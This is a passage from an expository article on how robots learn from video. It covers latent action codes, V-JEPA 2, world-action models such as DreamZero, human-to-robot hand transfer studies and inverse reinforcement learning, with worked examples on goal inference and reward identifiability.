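Nikulin and colleagues measured how much distractions affect control. They used four simulated bodies, including a running cheetah and a walking humanoid, with 5,000 recorded runs of each. To add distractions, they played videos in the background, shook the camera and changed the bodies' colours. They scored each method against a policy cloned from the full set of true actions.

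Changes to the network made the codes eight times better, as measured by how accurately a simple formula could recover the true action from them. Part of the improvement came from enlarging each code from 128 numbers to 8,192. The larger codes had room for the action, but also for a lot of irrelevant detail that the policy then had to predict. The policy's performance doubled at best, and was only slightly better than cloning from the few labelled runs alone.

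The team then used true actions from about 2.5% of the data while the codes were still forming. This improved performance by a factor of 4.2 on average, to 44% of what cloning achieved with every label. Each method had the same videos and labels, so the improvement came from using the labels earlier.

The lid example shows why this works. Add a second term to the loss,

loss = ‖o′ − ô′‖² + λ‖a − Wz‖²

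where Wz is a simple prediction of the true action from the code and λ sets how much that prediction counts. Let a be +1 or −1 for the two directions of the lid. A code that describes the background now costs 1 + λ, because it reveals nothing about the action, and a code that describes the lid still costs 9. Once λ is greater than 8, describing the lid is the better choice.

A second recording of the same movement can help in a similar way. The encoder gets the movement against one background, or from one camera, and the decoder has to predict the next frame in the other recording. Only what the two recordings share helps with the prediction, and that is more likely to be the action. In a small grid world with random pixels in the bottom row, Lee and colleagues found that either remedy kept the noise out of the codes, while the standard model encoded more of it as it grew stronger.

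Labels and paired recordings both bring back some of the expense that latent actions were meant to avoid, so researchers are also looking for alternatives. *Segment to Focus* (2026) aims to correct the codes without action labels. *Motus* (2025) uses optical flow, an estimate of how each point in the picture moves, to represent the behaviour of different bodies in a common form. In *Olaf-World*, Jiang and Gu (2026) match the codes for a whole clip to the change that a separate, frozen video network detects in it. This makes the meaning of a code more consistent across scenes, and their simulated video worlds could then adapt to new controls with about a minute of labelled data. Optical flow also registers camera shake, though, so it can't separate the demonstrator's movements from other motion on its own.

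### Predicting what happens next

A network can also learn from video without producing any actions, real or invented. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained a network at Meta on more than a million hours of online video. They hid parts of each clip and had the network predict them as abstract features instead of pixels. Predicting features lets the network ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

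The team then froze this network and trained a second one on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. The second network is a world model, which means it predicts the consequences of actions. Given the current features and an action, it predicts the features that will follow.

To use it, a person gives the robot a picture of the goal. The robot then searches for the actions that minimise

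‖P(a₁, …, a_T; z) − z_goal‖₁

where z describes the current image, z_goal describes the goal image, P is the model's prediction after T actions, and the bars with a small 1 add up the absolute differences. In the tests, the robot planned one action at a time. It sampled 800 candidates, concentrated on the best ones and repeated this ten times. It then carried out the winner, took a new image and started again. Each action took 16 seconds to choose.

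The researchers compared the system with Octo, a behaviour-cloned policy that had learned from more than a million robot recordings. They used robot arms in two laboratories that neither system had encountered in training, with ten trials of each task per laboratory:

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 with robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
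| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of watching video, because the systems also choose actions in different ways. The figures are also rough, since the robot succeeded more often at placing a box than at just grasping one. For the placing tasks, people supplied two intermediate goal pictures, which removed some of the planning. Assran and colleagues also had to try several camera positions to find one that worked well. The model has to infer the direction of the robot's "left" from the image, which often doesn't show the robot's base.

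World-action models, which became prominent in 2026, predict the coming video and the robot's actions together. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, describe one from NVIDIA called DreamZero. In simplified form, it splits the problem in two:

p(o′, a | o) = p(o′ | o) × p(a | o, o′)

Here o′ is the next stretch of video and a is the sequence of actions that goes with it. The first factor predicts what a successful attempt will look like. The second is an inverse dynamics model, which finds the actions that would produce the predicted video. Video without actions can train the first factor, but the second needs recordings from the robot. DreamZero started from a video generator trained on web video and then learned from about 500 hours of teleoperation.

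To test whether the model could learn more from human video, the team recorded 12 minutes of people doing nine tasks missing from the robot data, and trained only the model's video predictions on those recordings. Average progress on the tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. Twenty minutes of video from another kind of robot raised it to 55.4%. The standard errors are large, at 7.6 points before the human video and 10.4 after, so the results are an early sign that the method works but don't measure its benefit precisely.

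Most of DreamZero's failures came from predicting the wrong video, which the robot then carried out accurately. More training video could reduce these failures, but it is less likely to help with tasks that need precision finer than a centimetre, such as inserting a key. Ye and colleagues say the model has the same weakness on these tasks as other policies trained by behaviour cloning.

The usual training also avoids part of the correspondence problem. *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* (2026) points out that the starting image and the future the model must predict normally come from the same recording. The model therefore learns how a person's movement continues and how a robot's does, but never has to predict the robot's movement from the person's.

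### Rewarding the robot for matching the video

The fourth approach uses RL and lets the robot find the actions by practising. The video supplies the reward, for example

rₜ = −‖φ(sₜ) − φ(sₜ*)‖²

where sₜ is the robot's situation at time t, sₜ* is the demonstrator's, and φ turns each into a list of numbers to compare. The closer the match, the higher the reward.

Baker and colleagues describe several ways to learn from video when the actions are missing. Peng and colleagues tracked the positions of bodies in videos and trained agents to match them. Other teams compared features from a neural network, which can work when positions are hard to track. A related method, GAIL, rewards the learner for behaviour indistinguishable from the demonstrator's.

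The choice of φ determines what the robot learns. If φ measures the positions of the fingers, the reward favours imitation, and a two-fingered gripper can never match a human hand exactly. If φ measures only the angle of the lid, the robot can turn the lid in any way, which is emulation. An engineer has to choose between these in advance, whereas a child watching someone open the jar has to decide for itself.

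Neither version requires action labels, but in both the robot has to practice, and it must find the right movements by chance before the reward can strengthen them. If the lid never moves, every attempt gets the same poor score for lid angle. Baker's team avoided such methods for this reason.

### Acting before watching

Babies learn what their own movements do while they are also watching other people, and the mitten experiments suggest that a little practice at picking up toys changes how they interpret someone else's reach. Most of the video methods start with watching and add actions later. V-JEPA 2 trained on a million hours of video before it received any data about a robot's actions, and standard latent action models add real actions only at the end.

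Baker and colleagues summarise the method closest to the infant's order of learning, which Faraz Torabi and colleagues published in 2018. The learner acts, records what each action does, and trains an inverse dynamics model on this experience. It then uses the model to label the actions in a demonstrator's video, clones the labelled behaviour and tries it out, which produces more training data for the model. The labels are the learner's own commands from the beginning, and nobody has to record the demonstrator's actions.

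However, the learner can reliably label only the kinds of movement it has already made. If it has never twisted anything, its model will probably mislabel a twist, and the cloned policy may then never produce the twists that would correct the model. Baker's team also started with the effects of actions and then moved to unlabelled video, but they used the experience of paid players, who had already reached most of the situations that matter in Minecraft. The inverse model therefore didn't depend on a beginner's exploration.

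The experiment by Nikulin and colleagues gives the best evidence that timing matters, because the same labels helped much more when they were used while the codes were being learned than afterward. It doesn't show that experience must come first, since the labels and the video were used together. For simple tasks, late experience can be enough. Garrido and colleagues learned their codes entirely from online video, then trained a small network to translate a robot's known actions into those codes. Their system planned how to move an arm to a given position about as well as V-JEPA 2's robot model. The translation worked only when the network also received recent images, because the right code depended on the camera's position.

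Starting with video does reduce the recording time needed on a robot. After its video and robot training, DreamZero needed only 30 minutes of recordings to control a new robot, although the old and new robots both had two arms with similar grippers. Nikulin and colleagues ran a harder test, learning codes from three of their simulated bodies and transferring them to the fourth. Using labels from the fourth body while learning the codes improved the result, but cloning from those labels alone worked at least as well.

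## Transfer from human hands to robot hands

When a video shows the demonstrator's hands clearly, software can estimate how they moved. These movements supply the actions missing from the video, so a policy can train on them by behaviour cloning. The main difficulty is the embodiment gap, the difference in body, senses and control between the demonstrator and the machine that learns.

### From a head camera to robot actions

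Suppose someone opens a jar while wearing a head camera. The software must first work out how the camera moved, because a turn of the head makes a still hand appear to move. It tracks fixed points in the room, such as the corner of a worktop, and calculates the camera's path from how they shift in the picture. If the head moves 5 centimetres to the right and the software registers only 3, a hand that stayed still will seem to have moved 2 centimetres to the left.

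A network then estimates the positions of points on each hand, usually the joints and fingertips. Depth is the hardest part. For a simple camera,

Z = fX / u

where Z is the distance to the hand, X is the hand's real width, u is its width in the picture in pixels, and f is a constant of the camera. If f is 600 and a hand 8 centimetres wide covers 96 pixels, it is 50 centimetres away. If the hand is really 8.8 centimetres wide, it is 55 centimetres away, but the picture looks the same.

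*What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (Li, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) measured these errors on videos of cooking that several other cameras had also filmed, so the researchers could calculate where the hands really were. A leading single-camera method misplaced the joints by 186 millimetres on average. The error fell to 16 millimetres after the researchers shifted, turned and resized each estimated hand to fit the real one, so the method had got the shape of the hand roughly right but put it in the wrong place.

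The next step reduces this problem by describing the wrist's movement relative to where it started:

Δp(t) = p(t) − p(0)

where p(t) is the wrist's position in the room at time t. Engineers do a similar calculation for the wrist's rotation. If the estimate is 10 centimetres too far to the left throughout, the error cancels. An error that changes during the movement doesn't cancel, and Li and colleagues found that over one second the noise in depth can be larger than the movement itself.

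Finally, the software translates the person's fingers into positions for the robot's joints, which engineers call retargeting. For a robot hand with fingers, a typical method searches for the joint angles q that minimise

Σₖ ‖rₖ(q) − hₖ‖²

where hₖ is the position of the person's fingertip k and rₖ(q) is where the robot's matching fingertip would be. The search excludes angles the robot can't reach. For a simple gripper, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, use the distance d between thumb and index fingertip:

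g = (d − d_closed) / (d_open − d_closed)

The value g is 0 for a closed gripper and 1 for an open one. If the two reference distances are 1 and 9 centimetres, fingers on either side of a 7-centimetre lid give a g of 0.75, whether they rest on the lid or squeeze it hard.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out a further problem in *EgoEngine*: a video shows where a hand went but not the command that sent it there. Many robot hands move towards a commanded position. If the command puts the fingertips exactly on the surface of the lid, they will touch it without gripping. To squeeze, the robot has to aim for a point slightly inside the lid, which the fingertips in the video never reached.

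Developers deal with bad estimates partly by discarding them. Ma and colleagues cut recordings wherever the estimated hand or camera jumps abruptly, and remove badly framed hands and long idle periods. They keep 50,000 of about 104,000 hours of video. *JoyAI-RA 0.5* scores each recovered hand path by how visible the hand is, how well the estimate fits the picture and how steady it is over time. Only high-scoring paths become movements for the robot to copy.

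### What better tracking is worth

Li and colleagues also tested how much these errors affect a robot. They trained policies on 28 hours of the cooking videos and 150 robot demonstrations per task, then tested them on six tasks with new objects and backgrounds. Average success was 12% with robot data alone, 24.7% with hand positions from a single camera, and 41.5% with the accurate positions. The uncertainty is large (17 points either way for the single-camera figure), but when the team added noise to the accurate positions on two of the tasks, success fell from 48% to 30% and then to 20%.

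The people also wore a wide-angle camera, which made objects look smaller than they did through the robot's camera. On a spatula task, adding human video with a badly mismatched scale did not help (25% success, compared with 26% without the video). Matching the apparent size of objects roughly doubled the success rate.

### A person as one more robot

In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) treated the person as another kind of robot. They started with π0.5, a Physical Intelligence model that had already completed pretraining, a long first stage of training on many robots, homes and tasks. They then fine-tuned it, training it further on a smaller set of data for particular tasks. Half of this data came from people and half from the most similar robot task.

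The human data totaled only 14 hours. The people wore cameras on their heads and wrists, repeated each task many times and kept their hands in view. The model learned to predict their hand movements in almost the same format as robot movements. The team thought it too hard to estimate how far a person's hand was open, so the model learned when to close the gripper from robot data alone.

Each test involved something that only the human data had shown:

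| Task | Shown only by people | Robot data only | Robot and human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | This particular home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | This particular home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | Some of the objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | Which colour goes in which carton | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows give success rates, and the others score how many items the robot put in the right place. In the egg task, the robot could already pick up eggs and put them in cartons, but without human data it chose between the cartons more or less at random. The human videos taught it where each egg belonged. In a later version of the paper, Kareer and colleagues add a task in which the robot sorts tools into a toolbox and latches the lids. Human video raised its score by 59 percentage points. Here too, the robot data already contained the separate movements, and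 only the combination was new.

The benefit of adding human video depended on how broad the pretraining was. The researchers repeated the tests with models pretrained on different shares of the available scenes and tasks. At 0% and 25%, human video didn't help. On the dresser task it didn't help at 50% either, and may have done harm. The gains became substantial at 75%, and were larger still when pretraining included other kinds of robot.

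On the egg and dresser tasks, human data worked nearly as well as a similar amount of data from the robot itself, but the robot's own data was much better for clearing the table. Data from a different robot arm also helped with clearing the table but, like the human data, didn't match the robot's own. This supports the idea that the model can use human data as it would data from another unfamiliar robot.

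### Twenty thousand hours of hands

In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) started with human video instead. They pretrained a vision-language-action model on 20,854 hours of first-person footage from homes, shops and workshops, with estimated wrist movements and finger positions retargeted to a robot hand with 22 joints.

To see how the amount of video matters, they trained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours and measured how well each predicted people's hand movements in new videos. The error closely followed

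L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D

where L is the average squared error and D is the amount of video. Each doubling of the data therefore lowers the error by the same amount, about 0.002. The paper gives D in hours, but the formula would then produce a negative error beyond about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. D is presumably in thousands of hours, which gives an error of 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000. Even then the line would reach zero at about 3 million hours, so the trend has to flatten out somewhere before that.

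After further training on up to 100 robot demonstrations per task, the robot's average completion score on five difficult tasks also rose, from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000 hours. The tasks included separating one card from a deck, unscrewing a bottle cap and moving liquid with a syringe. Models that predicted human hands better also controlled the robot better, but this relationship was measured at only five dataset sizes.

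Finger data also mattered, as models pretrained only on wrist movements often gripped tools too weakly or closed the hand too early. Retargeted joint angles worked most consistently, while fingertip positions gave mixed results because a small error could produce an implausible arrangement of the robot's joints.

Zheng and colleagues added a training stage between the large human dataset and the final tasks, using about 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data. People and robots did the same 344 tabletop tasks with the same camera arrangement, and the people wore gloves that tracked their fingers accurately. From this smaller dataset, the model learns how the movements it learned from people correspond to the robot's cameras and commands.

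The team tested its contribution on two tasks absent from the matched data. For each shirt or bottle, the model received one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. It succeeded 88% of the time at folding a shirt and 55% at unscrewing water bottles, while models that skipped either earlier stage failed. The bottle task is the closest of these experiments to the child's jar. The robot's typical problem there was keeping a steady hold after the cap came off. Learning from a single robot demonstration is less impressive than it sounds, because the matched data already included similar basic movements.

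### Which movements improve

A robot can complete more tasks because it reaches the right place more often, or because it uses its fingers better once it gets there. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured these two improvements separately. The study kept the robot data fixed at about 350 hours and varied the human video from 1% to 100% of roughly 1,850 hours. Every model trained for the same number of steps with the same proportion of robot examples, so a larger human dataset meant more variety and less repetition.

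When the amount of human data used rose from 1% to 100%, a vision-language-action model's error in predicting a real robot's future wrist position fell by 20.2%, and a world-action model's fell by 18.8%. For a simulated robot, the reductions were 14.6% and 9.6%. Errors in wrist rotation and fingertip position didn't fall consistently.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that tracking errors hide small finger movements more easily than large wrist movements. In practice, human and robot bodies also differ most in their fingers. A slight change in position can alter which part of a finger touches an object, and a robot may need to adjust differently than a person would to keep hold of it.

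After further training on the simulated robot's tasks, the success rate rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for the vision-language-action model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the world-action model. Each figure comes from 240 trials, so differences this small could be due to chance, although both models improved.

Although these gains were modest, the variety of the human videos made a large difference. When the researchers replaced the mixed videos with a similar amount of footage from a single collection of tabletop tasks, the error in wrist position was 2.8 to 5.7 times as high. Detailed captions and clips that showed a complete action also helped.

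### An hour of people or an hour of robots

Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) compared the two sources directly in *HumanScale*. They pretrained one world-action model on 5,000 hours of human video and another on 5,000 hours of data from various robots, then trained both on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations. On tasks from those demonstrations, the models had similar errors in predicting a robot's actions, at 0.0067 after pretraining on human video and 0.0071 after pretraining on robot data. On 25 new tasks, the errors were 0.0204 and 0.0254 respectively. Adding more robot data had barely reduced the robot-pretrained model's error on the new tasks.

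The human videos covered more places and activities, and people also work faster. A hundred hours of recording contained about 45,000 human demonstrations but only 8,000 robot ones. Matching the datasets by hours therefore gave the human side many more examples, so the comparison is fair for judging how useful an hour of recording is, but not a single demonstration.

*HumanScale* also reports tests on a real robot. The model with human pretraining succeeded 92.5% of the time with familiar objects and 90% with new ones, compared with 40% and 0% for a baseline. But the baseline was a general video model with neither human nor robot pretraining, so the prediction errors are the only evidence that human video works better than robot data.

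In *Open-HumanWAM*, from November 2026, much of the same team increased the human data to 50,000 hours. Success on simulated tasks under unfamiliar conditions rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the human data, and rose faster when the added hours also included new tasks and scenes. The team then tested models on 20 real tasks without further training. A model trained on 14,600 hours of robot data alone succeeded 20% of the time, and adding 45,900 hours of human data raised this to 30.5%.

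### Making robot demonstrations from human video

All of these projects use some robot data. Liu and colleagues tried to do without it by turning each human video into an artificial robot demonstration. They used camera glasses to film 200 demonstrations of four tasks and rebuilt each scene in a simulator, including the path of the object the person handled.

Retargeting the person's movements to the simulated robot worked in only 10% of cases, so the system corrects them. It rewards the simulated robot with

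r = C − e

where e is the difference between the object's position and angle in the simulator and in the video, and C is the largest difference allowed. If replaying the person's movement fails, the system searches for small corrections, and if that fails too, it uses reinforcement learning. This raised success in the simulator to 90%. Extra rewards keep the robot close to the human movement, but the main reward is for reproducing what happened to the object, which makes the method mostly emulation. The system also removes the person from the video and draws the robot in their place.

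The researchers trained policies on the results and tested them on a real robot:

| Task | Retargeted human video | *EgoEngine* | Teleoperated demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a mustard bottle | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| Putting a cube in a drawer | 10% | 35% | 80% |
| Holding a water bottle to a flower | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Hitting a nail with a hammer | 0% | 60% | 25% |

Correcting the movements accounted for most of the gain. Without the edited pictures, average success was still 43%, compared with 51% for the full system. So a robot can learn these tasks without teleoperation, but the method needs a 3D model of each object and has trouble with soft ones. It is also slow, as a single graphics card produced fewer than three demonstrations an hour.

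### Why the results seem to conflict

The experiments differ in more ways than their headlines suggest:

| Project | Human data | Robot's hand | Compared with | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kareer and colleagues | 14 hours | Gripper | The same model without human data | Scores on a real robot |
| Zheng and colleagues | 1,000 to 20,854 hours | 22 joints | Less human data | Task completion on a real robot |
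| Yuan and colleagues | About 18 to 1,850 hours | Five fingers | Less human data | Errors in predicted movements |
| *HumanScale* | 100 to 5,000 hours | Gripper | Equal hours of robot data | Errors in predicted movements |

*EgoScale* found that human video helps with delicate finger tasks, while *EgoStudy* found no consistent improvement in predicting finger movements. Both findings can be right, because *EgoScale* used over ten times as much video and also trained its robot on demonstrations of each task, which could have taught the fingers how to move. Its comparison of finger data with wrist data shows that finger labels are useful, but not that finger control keeps improving with more video. Separate wrist and finger errors for a robot trained on 20,000 hours of video would help settle the question, but nobody has published them.

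Kareer and colleagues found that human video helped only after varied robot pretraining, whereas Zheng and colleagues started with human video. One likely reason is that Zheng and colleagues had 20,000 hours of it, enough to teach a model about hands in general, while Kareer and colleagues had only 14. Perhaps a model first needs varied data, whether from humans or robots. A result from Li and colleagues complicates this, because 28 hours of human video helped their model a great deal without robot pretraining. But they matched the cameras and gave the network separate parts for human and robot movements, so it had less to learn.

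The robot data that beat human video at clearing a table came from the same robot doing the same task, whereas the robot data in *HumanScale* came from other tasks and a mixture of robots. A few hours of data from the right robot and task can be more useful than human video, even if thousands of hours of loosely related robot data are not.

### One code for two bodies

Kareer and colleagues also examined how their models represented images. They averaged a model's internal activity for each image and plotted the averages in two dimensions, with images that produced similar activity close together. Without robot pretraining, the human and robot images formed separate groups. As pretraining became more varied, the groups began to overlap, and the models with more overlap also learned more from human video. Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) notes that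 every model received the same human data, and only during fine-tuning. The overlap must therefore have come from the variety of the robot data.

Transfer from human hands to robot hands resembles the way mirror neurons work. In both cases, similar internal activity accompanies the acts of two different bodies. If Heyes is right about how mirror neurons form, experience can produce this match in both cases.

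The network and the monkey learn from very different kinds of experience, though. The engineers labelled the human videos with hand movements in nearly the same format as the robot's actions, then trained the network to predict those labels. Much of the correspondence problem was solved before training began, when someone decided which part of a human hand should count as the robot's gripper. A monkey gets no such labels, and in Heyes's theory it forms the link by seeing and feeling its own movements at the same time.

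Mirror neurons fire while a monkey observes another individual, but Kareer's robot sees only its own arms and surroundings when it acts, and the human videos affect it only through earlier training. *Open-HumanWAM* comes a little closer to watching, because its robot can follow a picture of the desired result that includes a person's hands, although the picture shows only the goal and not the movement.

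The map is also a much cruder measurement than recordings from single neurons. Human and robot images could appear close together on it because both contain eggs and cartons, even if the network represents the two hands quite differently. Chatzimichail and colleagues used a stricter test with monkeys. They trained a classifier on the grips a monkey used and tested it on the grips the monkey saw. The equivalent here would be to train a classifier on robot grips and test it on human ones.

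A model can also benefit from human video without this overlap. In *EgoStudy*, both the vision-language-action model and the world-action model became better at predicting wrist movements as the human data grew, but human and robot representations moved closer together only in the vision-language-action model. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that has to predict future video must keep track of what each kind of hand looks like.

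Forcing human and robot representations to overlap has not helped much either. A method that does this averaged 16.6% success in tests by Li and colleagues, compared with 14.7% for a similar network without it. Their best network had separate parts for encoding and producing each body's movements and reached 41.5%, but sharing those parts reduced success to 17.5%. A cook and a robot may do different things with the same bowl, and a network that represented the two scenes identically would have to produce the same movement for both.

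## Inferring the goal behind a demonstration

Suppose a robot learns from recordings of people twisting lids off jars, then comes across a jar with a clip-top lid. With a cloned policy, the robot will probably try to twist the lid, because people did so in every recording. If it had learned that people wanted the jar open, it could look for another way to open it.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) illustrates the same point with an argument from economics. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that people change how they make decisions when government policy changes, so a model fitted to their old behaviour may fail under the new policy. To predict how they will respond, an economist needs to know what they want.

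### How people infer goals

Planning starts with a goal and works out the actions. Inverse planning starts with the actions and works out the goal, using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the probability that someone with that goal would act this way, assuming that people pursue their goals fairly efficiently. The second is how likely the goal was before the observer saw anything.

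Suppose an adult holds the lid of a jar under hot water. Before seeing this, an observer thinks there is a 60% chance that she is washing the jar and a 40% chance that she is trying to loosen the lid. Someone washing a jar would wet only the lid 5% of the time, and someone loosening it would do so 30% of the time. Multiplying gives 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 for washing and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 for loosening, so the observer should now be 0.12 / (0.03 + 0.12) = 80% confident that she wants the jar open. Unlike direct matching, this calculation doesn't require the observer to simulate the adult's movements.

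In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people's judgements follow this rule. Sixteen participants watched a dot, which the researchers described as an intelligent alien, move through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals. Each of the 99 animations paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

In the best model, the dot usually took a short route to its goal but sometimes switched goals. The model's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match. But a much simpler rule, that the dot was heading for whatever it had last moved towards, reached 0.96.

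The simple rule and the inverse planning model differed most when the maze had a wall with a gap in it. In some animations the dot went around the wall, although the gap offered a shorter route to goal B. The dot's latest moves fitted goals A and B equally well, so the simple rule rated the two goals about equally likely. People, like the inverse planning model, rated A nearly twice as likely as B, as if they had reasoned that a dot heading for B would have used the gap.

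Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of the new lid. After watching a dot travel to its goal, sometimes with a detour, 23 people judged which route it would take from a different starting point. A model that could infer an intermediate stop correlated with their answers at 0.96, compared with 0.54 for an extended version of the simple rule. People had inferred a goal from one set of movements and used it to predict others. However, a maze has few possible goals, and the participants already knew that the dots had goals.

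### From demonstrations to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the machine counterpart of inverse planning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Given a demonstrator's policy, they asked which rewards would make that policy the best one. If the reward depends only on the state, the condition is that no other action leads to a better future than the demonstrator's:

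Σ P(s′|s, a\*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)

Here a\* is the demonstrator's action, a is any alternative, P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads to state s′, and V(s′) is the total reward the demonstrator can expect from there.

A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition, because it makes every action equally good. As Cao and colleagues explain, Ng and Russell therefore chose the reward that separated the demonstrator's policy most clearly from the alternatives. Their condition also assumes a perfect demonstrator, so there may be no sensible reward that fits a person who sometimes fumbles a lid.

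Brian Ziebart and colleagues dealt with imperfect demonstrators by using the principle of maximum entropy, which favours the explanation that fits the data while assuming as little else as possible. In the version that Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the demonstrator prefers better actions but doesn't always choose them:

P(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s, a))

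Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, including the rewards that follow, and β measures how consistently the demonstrator picks the better action. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always chooses the best action. The method works as follows:

1. The engineer lists features that might matter to the demonstrator, such as an open jar, a spill or the effort involved. Each feature gets a weight, and the reward is the weighted sum.
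2. The program works backwards from the end of the task to calculate Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], where V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, a)) adds up over all the actions available in s.
3. It converts the Q values into action probabilities.
4. It calculates how often a person acting this way would encounter each feature, and compares the result with the demonstrations. If the real demonstrator spilled less than predicted, the weight on spilling goes down.
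5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the predictions match.

Suppose the only choice is whether to steady the jar on the table, and the demonstrator does so 8 times out of 10. With β = 1 and a starting weight of 0, the program predicts 5 out of 10. It raises the weight to ln 4, or about 1.39, where the prediction reaches 8 out of 10.

The logarithm in step 2 makes V count every good continuation, not only the best one. Suppose three routes across a city are equally good and two of them begin with the same turn. The formula gives that turn a probability of two thirds, so each route gets one third. If V counted only the best continuation, that turn would get one half, and the two routes that share it would get a quarter each.

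*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied an earlier version to GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. This version assigns probabilities to whole routes, and it learned from the records how much drivers disliked different turns and types of road. Given the start and destination of 7,403 other trips, it predicted routes that matched, on average, 78.8% of the distance the driver covered, compared with 72.4% for a model that estimated the fastest route. The learned preferences carried over to new destinations, though all the trips were in the same area.

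### Different goals, same behaviour

Even perfect knowledge of what someone does can leave their goal uncertain. Suppose a person has two options, and the better one is worth Δ more to her than the other. The formula gives

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

She picks the better option with probability 0.88 whether Δ is 1 and β is 2, or Δ is 2 and β is 1. However many times she repeats this choice, we can't tell whether she cares a little and chooses carefully or cares twice as much and chooses less carefully.

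This doesn't matter if the same β applies to all her choices, because doubling every reward leaves her priorities unchanged, but it does if she is more careful at some times than others. Suppose she picks the better jar and the better mug equally often, but chooses mugs in the morning, when she is more alert. A robot that ignores the difference in alertness will overestimate how much she cares about mugs.

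Another ambiguity comes from reward shaping, which adds a term to the reward at every step:

r′ = r + γφ(s′) − φ(s)

where φ gives each state any number we like. Suppose opening a jar is worth 10 points, γ is 1, φ is 5 when the lid is loose, and φ is 0 when the jar is closed or open:

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Loosening the lid | 0 | 0 + 5 − 0 = 5 |
| Taking off the loose lid | 10 | 10 + 0 − 5 = 5 |
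| Tightening it again | 0 | 0 + 0 − 5 = −5 |

Opening the jar earns 10 points either way, and repeatedly loosening and tightening the lid earns nothing. Over a whole task, the added terms cancel except for −φ of the starting state and a term for the end, which is zero here. The demonstrator's actions can't change the starting state, so the best policy stays the same. An observer therefore can't tell whether she values a loose lid in itself or only as a step towards an open jar. Gleave and Toyer say engineers can ignore this ambiguity because shaping never changes which policy is best.

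They are more concerned about reward functions that match wherever the demonstrator has been but differ elsewhere. If every jar has a screw top, "twist the lid to the left" and "get the jar open" may predict the same behaviour. Cao and colleagues count how many reward values remain undetermined when an observer sees behaviour in only one environment. With 10 states and 4 actions in each, there are 40 values to find. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, which leaves 10 values undetermined.

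A second environment can supply the missing information. If the person is given a clip-top jar and unclips it, twisting probably wasn't her goal. Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant, which has no effect on behaviour. But they assume that the observer knows the demonstrator's β and that the demonstrator departs from the best action only as the formula describes.

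### Telling goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward and p is her planner, the process that turns what she wants into what she does, biases and errors included. Her policy is p(R). An observer who knows neither p nor R can explain any behaviour in several absurd ways:

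| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| Nothing at all | She would act this way whatever she wanted |
| To do exactly what she does at each moment | Perfectly |
| To avoid doing exactly that | As badly as possible |
| The opposite of her real goals | Like the real person, but with every goal reversed |

All four explanations predict her behaviour correctly in every situation, so watching her in more environments can't rule any of them out. A robot that accepted the fourth would work against everything she wanted.

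When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The first three explanations need little more than a description of what she does. A realistic explanation also has to describe her biases, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what she would pay for chocolate and why it has less effect on what she would pay for wine. The fourth explanation is the realistic one with two minus signs added, so it is about as simple.

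The argument has weak points. Program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex. But their result about reversed goals doesn't depend on that conjecture. In any reasonable language, simplicity alone isn't enough to distinguish a person's goals from their opposites.

People nevertheless judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. For example, most people would assume that someone who drops a jar and swears didn't mean to drop it. Engineers could build such assumptions into a robot, but people don't agree on all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Any formula for how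 wishes lead to actions will also simplify, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

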